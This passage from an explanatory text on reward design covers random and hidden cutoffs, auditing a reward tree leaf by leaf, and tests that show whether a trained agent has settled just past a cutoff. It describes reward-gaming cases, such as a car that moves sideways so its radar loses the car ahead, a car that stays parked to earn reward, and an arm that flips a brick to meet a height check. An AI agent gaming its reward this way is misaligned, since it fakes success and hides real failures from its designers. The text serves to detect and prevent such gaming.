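If the movement is useful, the designer can put the cutoff where the agent should be. With a cutoff at 3 seconds, the precise car settles at 3.18. But a higher cutoff is harder to find by trial and error, and an agent that starts too far away may no longer gain by crossing.

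### Random cutoffs

A designer can also draw the cutoff at random each time the program calculates a reward. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) proves that a suitable mix of cutoffs can reproduce any detection probability that never falls as the attacker's reward rises. A random cutoff therefore works like a ramp on average. If the required gap is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 3 seconds, the car's expected reward rises steadily as its gap grows from 2 to 3 seconds, and a car that controls its gap precisely moves to about 3.

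The safety-margin formula also applies when the cutoff is drawn at random from a bell curve. Suppose the cutoff has a mean of 2 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4. For the precise car, this has almost the same effect as driving erratically, so its best aim under the formula rises from 2.18 seconds to 3.17, close to an erratic car's safety margin. Its actual gap still has a standard deviation of only 0.05 seconds, so it falls below three seconds less than 0.1% of the time.

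This works only if the agent can't observe the draw before it acts. It also adds noise to the reward, which can slow learning. No experiment described here has tested it on a trained agent.

Research on random cutoffs for people mostly has the opposite aim of removing the incentive to move. Braverman and Garg give an example in which half the population has feature 1 and is unqualified, while the other half has feature 2 and is qualified. Changing from 1 to 2 costs 0.5, and acceptance is worth 1. Under any fixed cutoff, everyone gets the same result, so the rule is right half the time. If the institution instead accepts people with feature 1 half the time and always accepts people with feature 2, moving gains only 0.5, which doesn't exceed the cost, so nobody moves and accuracy rises to 75%.

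The paper proves that if the aim is accuracy minus the costs to qualified people, some best rule always has acceptance chances that rise too slowly to make moving worthwhile. A reward designer who wants the agent to move needs the expected reward to rise faster than the cost of moving.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the idea to any number of features. The best random rule can't be worse than the best fixed rule, because a fixed rule is a special case of a random one. They prove that the best random rule is strictly better if the best fixed rule still makes errors and two equally good fixed rules have no best response in common.

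*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that when an institution updates its rule after each person, making the random choice before people respond and letting them see it can help more than making it afterward. According to *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), researchers have largely neglected random methods in this setting.

Institutions may also struggle to keep their promise to randomise, because once nobody games the rule, going back to the plain cutoff would make their decisions more accurate. The law may require them to give the same result to applicants with the same features. A programmer faces neither problem and can commit to the random rule in code before training starts.

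### Hidden cutoffs

Keeping the rule secret is a weaker defence. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from the results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that secrecy can also increase the classifier's error. It defines the "price of opacity" as the error when people respond to their best guess at the rule, minus the error when they know it.

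Suppose the published cutoff is again 52, but people believe it is 51. Someone at 50 moves to 51 and is rejected, and someone already at 51 stays put and is also rejected. The guess is wrong about only one score, but the institution wrongly rejects qualified people at two. Ghalme and colleagues explain that such errors grow because people who game a rule gather near its boundary.

Secrecy can also reduce the institution's errors. If the cutoff is still at 50, people at 48 and 49 normally raise their scores to 50 and get in. If everyone believes it is 49, they stop there and the institution correctly rejects them. In Ghalme and colleagues' experiments with simulated data and loan applications, secrecy sometimes greatly increased the institution's errors, and it disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from.

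A cutoff is even harder to hide from an agent in training, because every reward gives the agent information about it. If the agent could set its gap exactly, eight well-chosen attempts would locate a cutoff between 0 and 2 seconds to within a hundredth of a second. Secrecy is more useful for a cutoff used only to test the finished agent.

### Auditing a tree leaf by leaf

A designer can check a reward tree for problems before any training. For each leaf, the designer lists its value, the amount of data behind it, the sides on which its region is unbounded, the features its path doesn't test and the easiest way for an agent to enter the region. The last item follows Hardt and colleagues' model, in which the agent moves to the easiest point to reach inside the region if it gives up less by doing so than it gains from the region's reward.

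The table applies this to the car-following tree. A hand-written tree has no training data, but the designer can run recorded drives through it. Suppose 10,000 seconds of motorway driving divide as shown.

| | Too close | Fast with room | Slow with room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per second | −1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Recorded seconds | 1,500 | 7,500 | 1,000 |
| Open sides | None | No upper limit on gap or speed | No upper limit on gap, no lower limit on speed |
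| Untested features | Speed, lane, braking, vehicle behind | Lane, braking, vehicle behind | Lane, braking, vehicle behind |
| Cheapest way in | No reason to enter | Move sideways until the radar loses the car ahead | Stay parked on an empty road |

The row on ways into the best region is the most revealing. Dropping back loses some points even if the car brakes hard, while moving sideways takes perhaps a second and loses no speed, so the easiest way in doesn't require a longer gap. The parked car is just as quick to spot.

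The designer should check how much data lies near each open side of a region, as well as the region's total. The fast region has 7,500 recorded seconds, but perhaps none above 40 m/s.

For a learned tree, the count also shows which values are less reliable. In the earlier example with 100 worthless leaves, subtracting 2.25 standard errors from each leaf's value lowers the highest value to about zero, both among the leaves with four observations and among those with 100. An agent that optimises these lower values has much less incentive to seek out leaves with few observations. The correction is too small if the observations come from the same run, because neighbouring time steps are nearly identical.

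After the audit, the designer might add an upper limit on speed, a test for the lane and a separate leaf for missing sensor readings. Each new test creates leaves that an agent can reach in new ways, so the designer has to repeat the audit.

An audit can miss a feature that nobody thought to measure. It also depends on someone thinking of the easiest way for an agent to reach each region, and Popov and colleagues mistakenly believed that only a gripping arm could raise the brick. Because an audit examines regions one at a time, it won't reveal that an agent gets more reward by lingering than by finishing. Finding that requires comparing whole episodes, as Knox and colleagues do when they check driving rewards. An ensemble with 10²⁴ possible boxes also has too many regions to list, so an audit can't check them all.

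### Plotting where a trained agent settles

After training, the designer can record how far the agent is from each cutoff at every step and plot how often each distance occurs. A cluster of distances just past a cutoff suggests that the cutoff determines the agent's behaviour. To check this, the designer can train a second agent without that rule and compare the two plots, whereas economists who look for such bunching have to estimate what people would have done without the cutoff.

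The plot works best for precise agents. By the safety-margin formula, the precise car has a gap between 2.0 and 2.3 seconds about 99% of the time. The erratic car responds to the same cutoff, but its gap is in that range only 1% to 2% of the time. Its plot shows a broad hump around 3.16 seconds that looks like ordinary cautious driving.

A designer can check a cutoff without extra training by scoring the same recorded drives again with a slightly stricter one. When the cutoff moves from 2.0 to 2.3 seconds, the share of time the precise car meets it falls from nearly 100% to under 1%, while the erratic car's share falls from 99.8% to 98.4%. A sharp drop means that a small error in the cutoff or the sensor would turn success into failure.

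### Shifting the cutoff and retraining

A stronger test is to move the cutoff, train the agent again and see whether its behaviour follows:

follow ratio = change in the agent's average position / change in the cutoff

A ratio near 1 means the cutoff sets the agent's position, and a ratio near 0 means something else does. If the designer moves the cutoff from 2.0 to 2.5 seconds and trains new agents successfully, the precise car should settle at 2.68 seconds and the erratic one at 3.66. Both ratios would be 1, so this test also shows the cutoff's effect on the erratic car, which was not visible in the plot.

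If the designer continues training an existing agent instead, the test needs a second copy that trains for just as long with the old cutoff, to separate the effect of the new cutoff from that of extra training. In fusion experiments by Tracey and colleagues, two-stage training lowered the X-point error by 0.38 cm, but a third of that reduction came from extra training alone.

The test also needs several runs for each cutoff. If an agent's average gap has a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds across runs, five runs per cutoff give a standard error of about 0.06 seconds for the difference between two cutoffs. That is enough to detect a shift of 0.5 seconds, but perhaps not one of 0.1 seconds.

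A low ratio can be misleading if the agent has stalled. A precise car that has settled at a gap of 2.18 seconds is more than six noise widths short of a new cutoff at 2.5, so it gets no signal to drop back and may never reach the cutoff. The designer can avoid this by raising the cutoff in steps smaller than the agent's safety margin, or by lowering it instead. With a new cutoff at 1.5 seconds, the small penalty for a longer gap leads the car to close the gap until it settles at about 1.68.

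The agent's behavior may also change abruptly when a cutoff moves. Raising the height cutoff above anything a flipped brick can reach would make flipping worthless, so the arm would have to find another way to earn the reward. Even a small shift can make an agent stop trying to enter a region if crossing the cutoff was barely worthwhile before.

A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since a car that obeys the speed limit should adjust its speed when the limit changes. And a car on the hard shoulder can have an ordinary gap to the car ahead. To check whether a gap is safe, the designer has to measure something the reward leaves out, for example by making the car ahead brake hard in the simulator and counting collisions.
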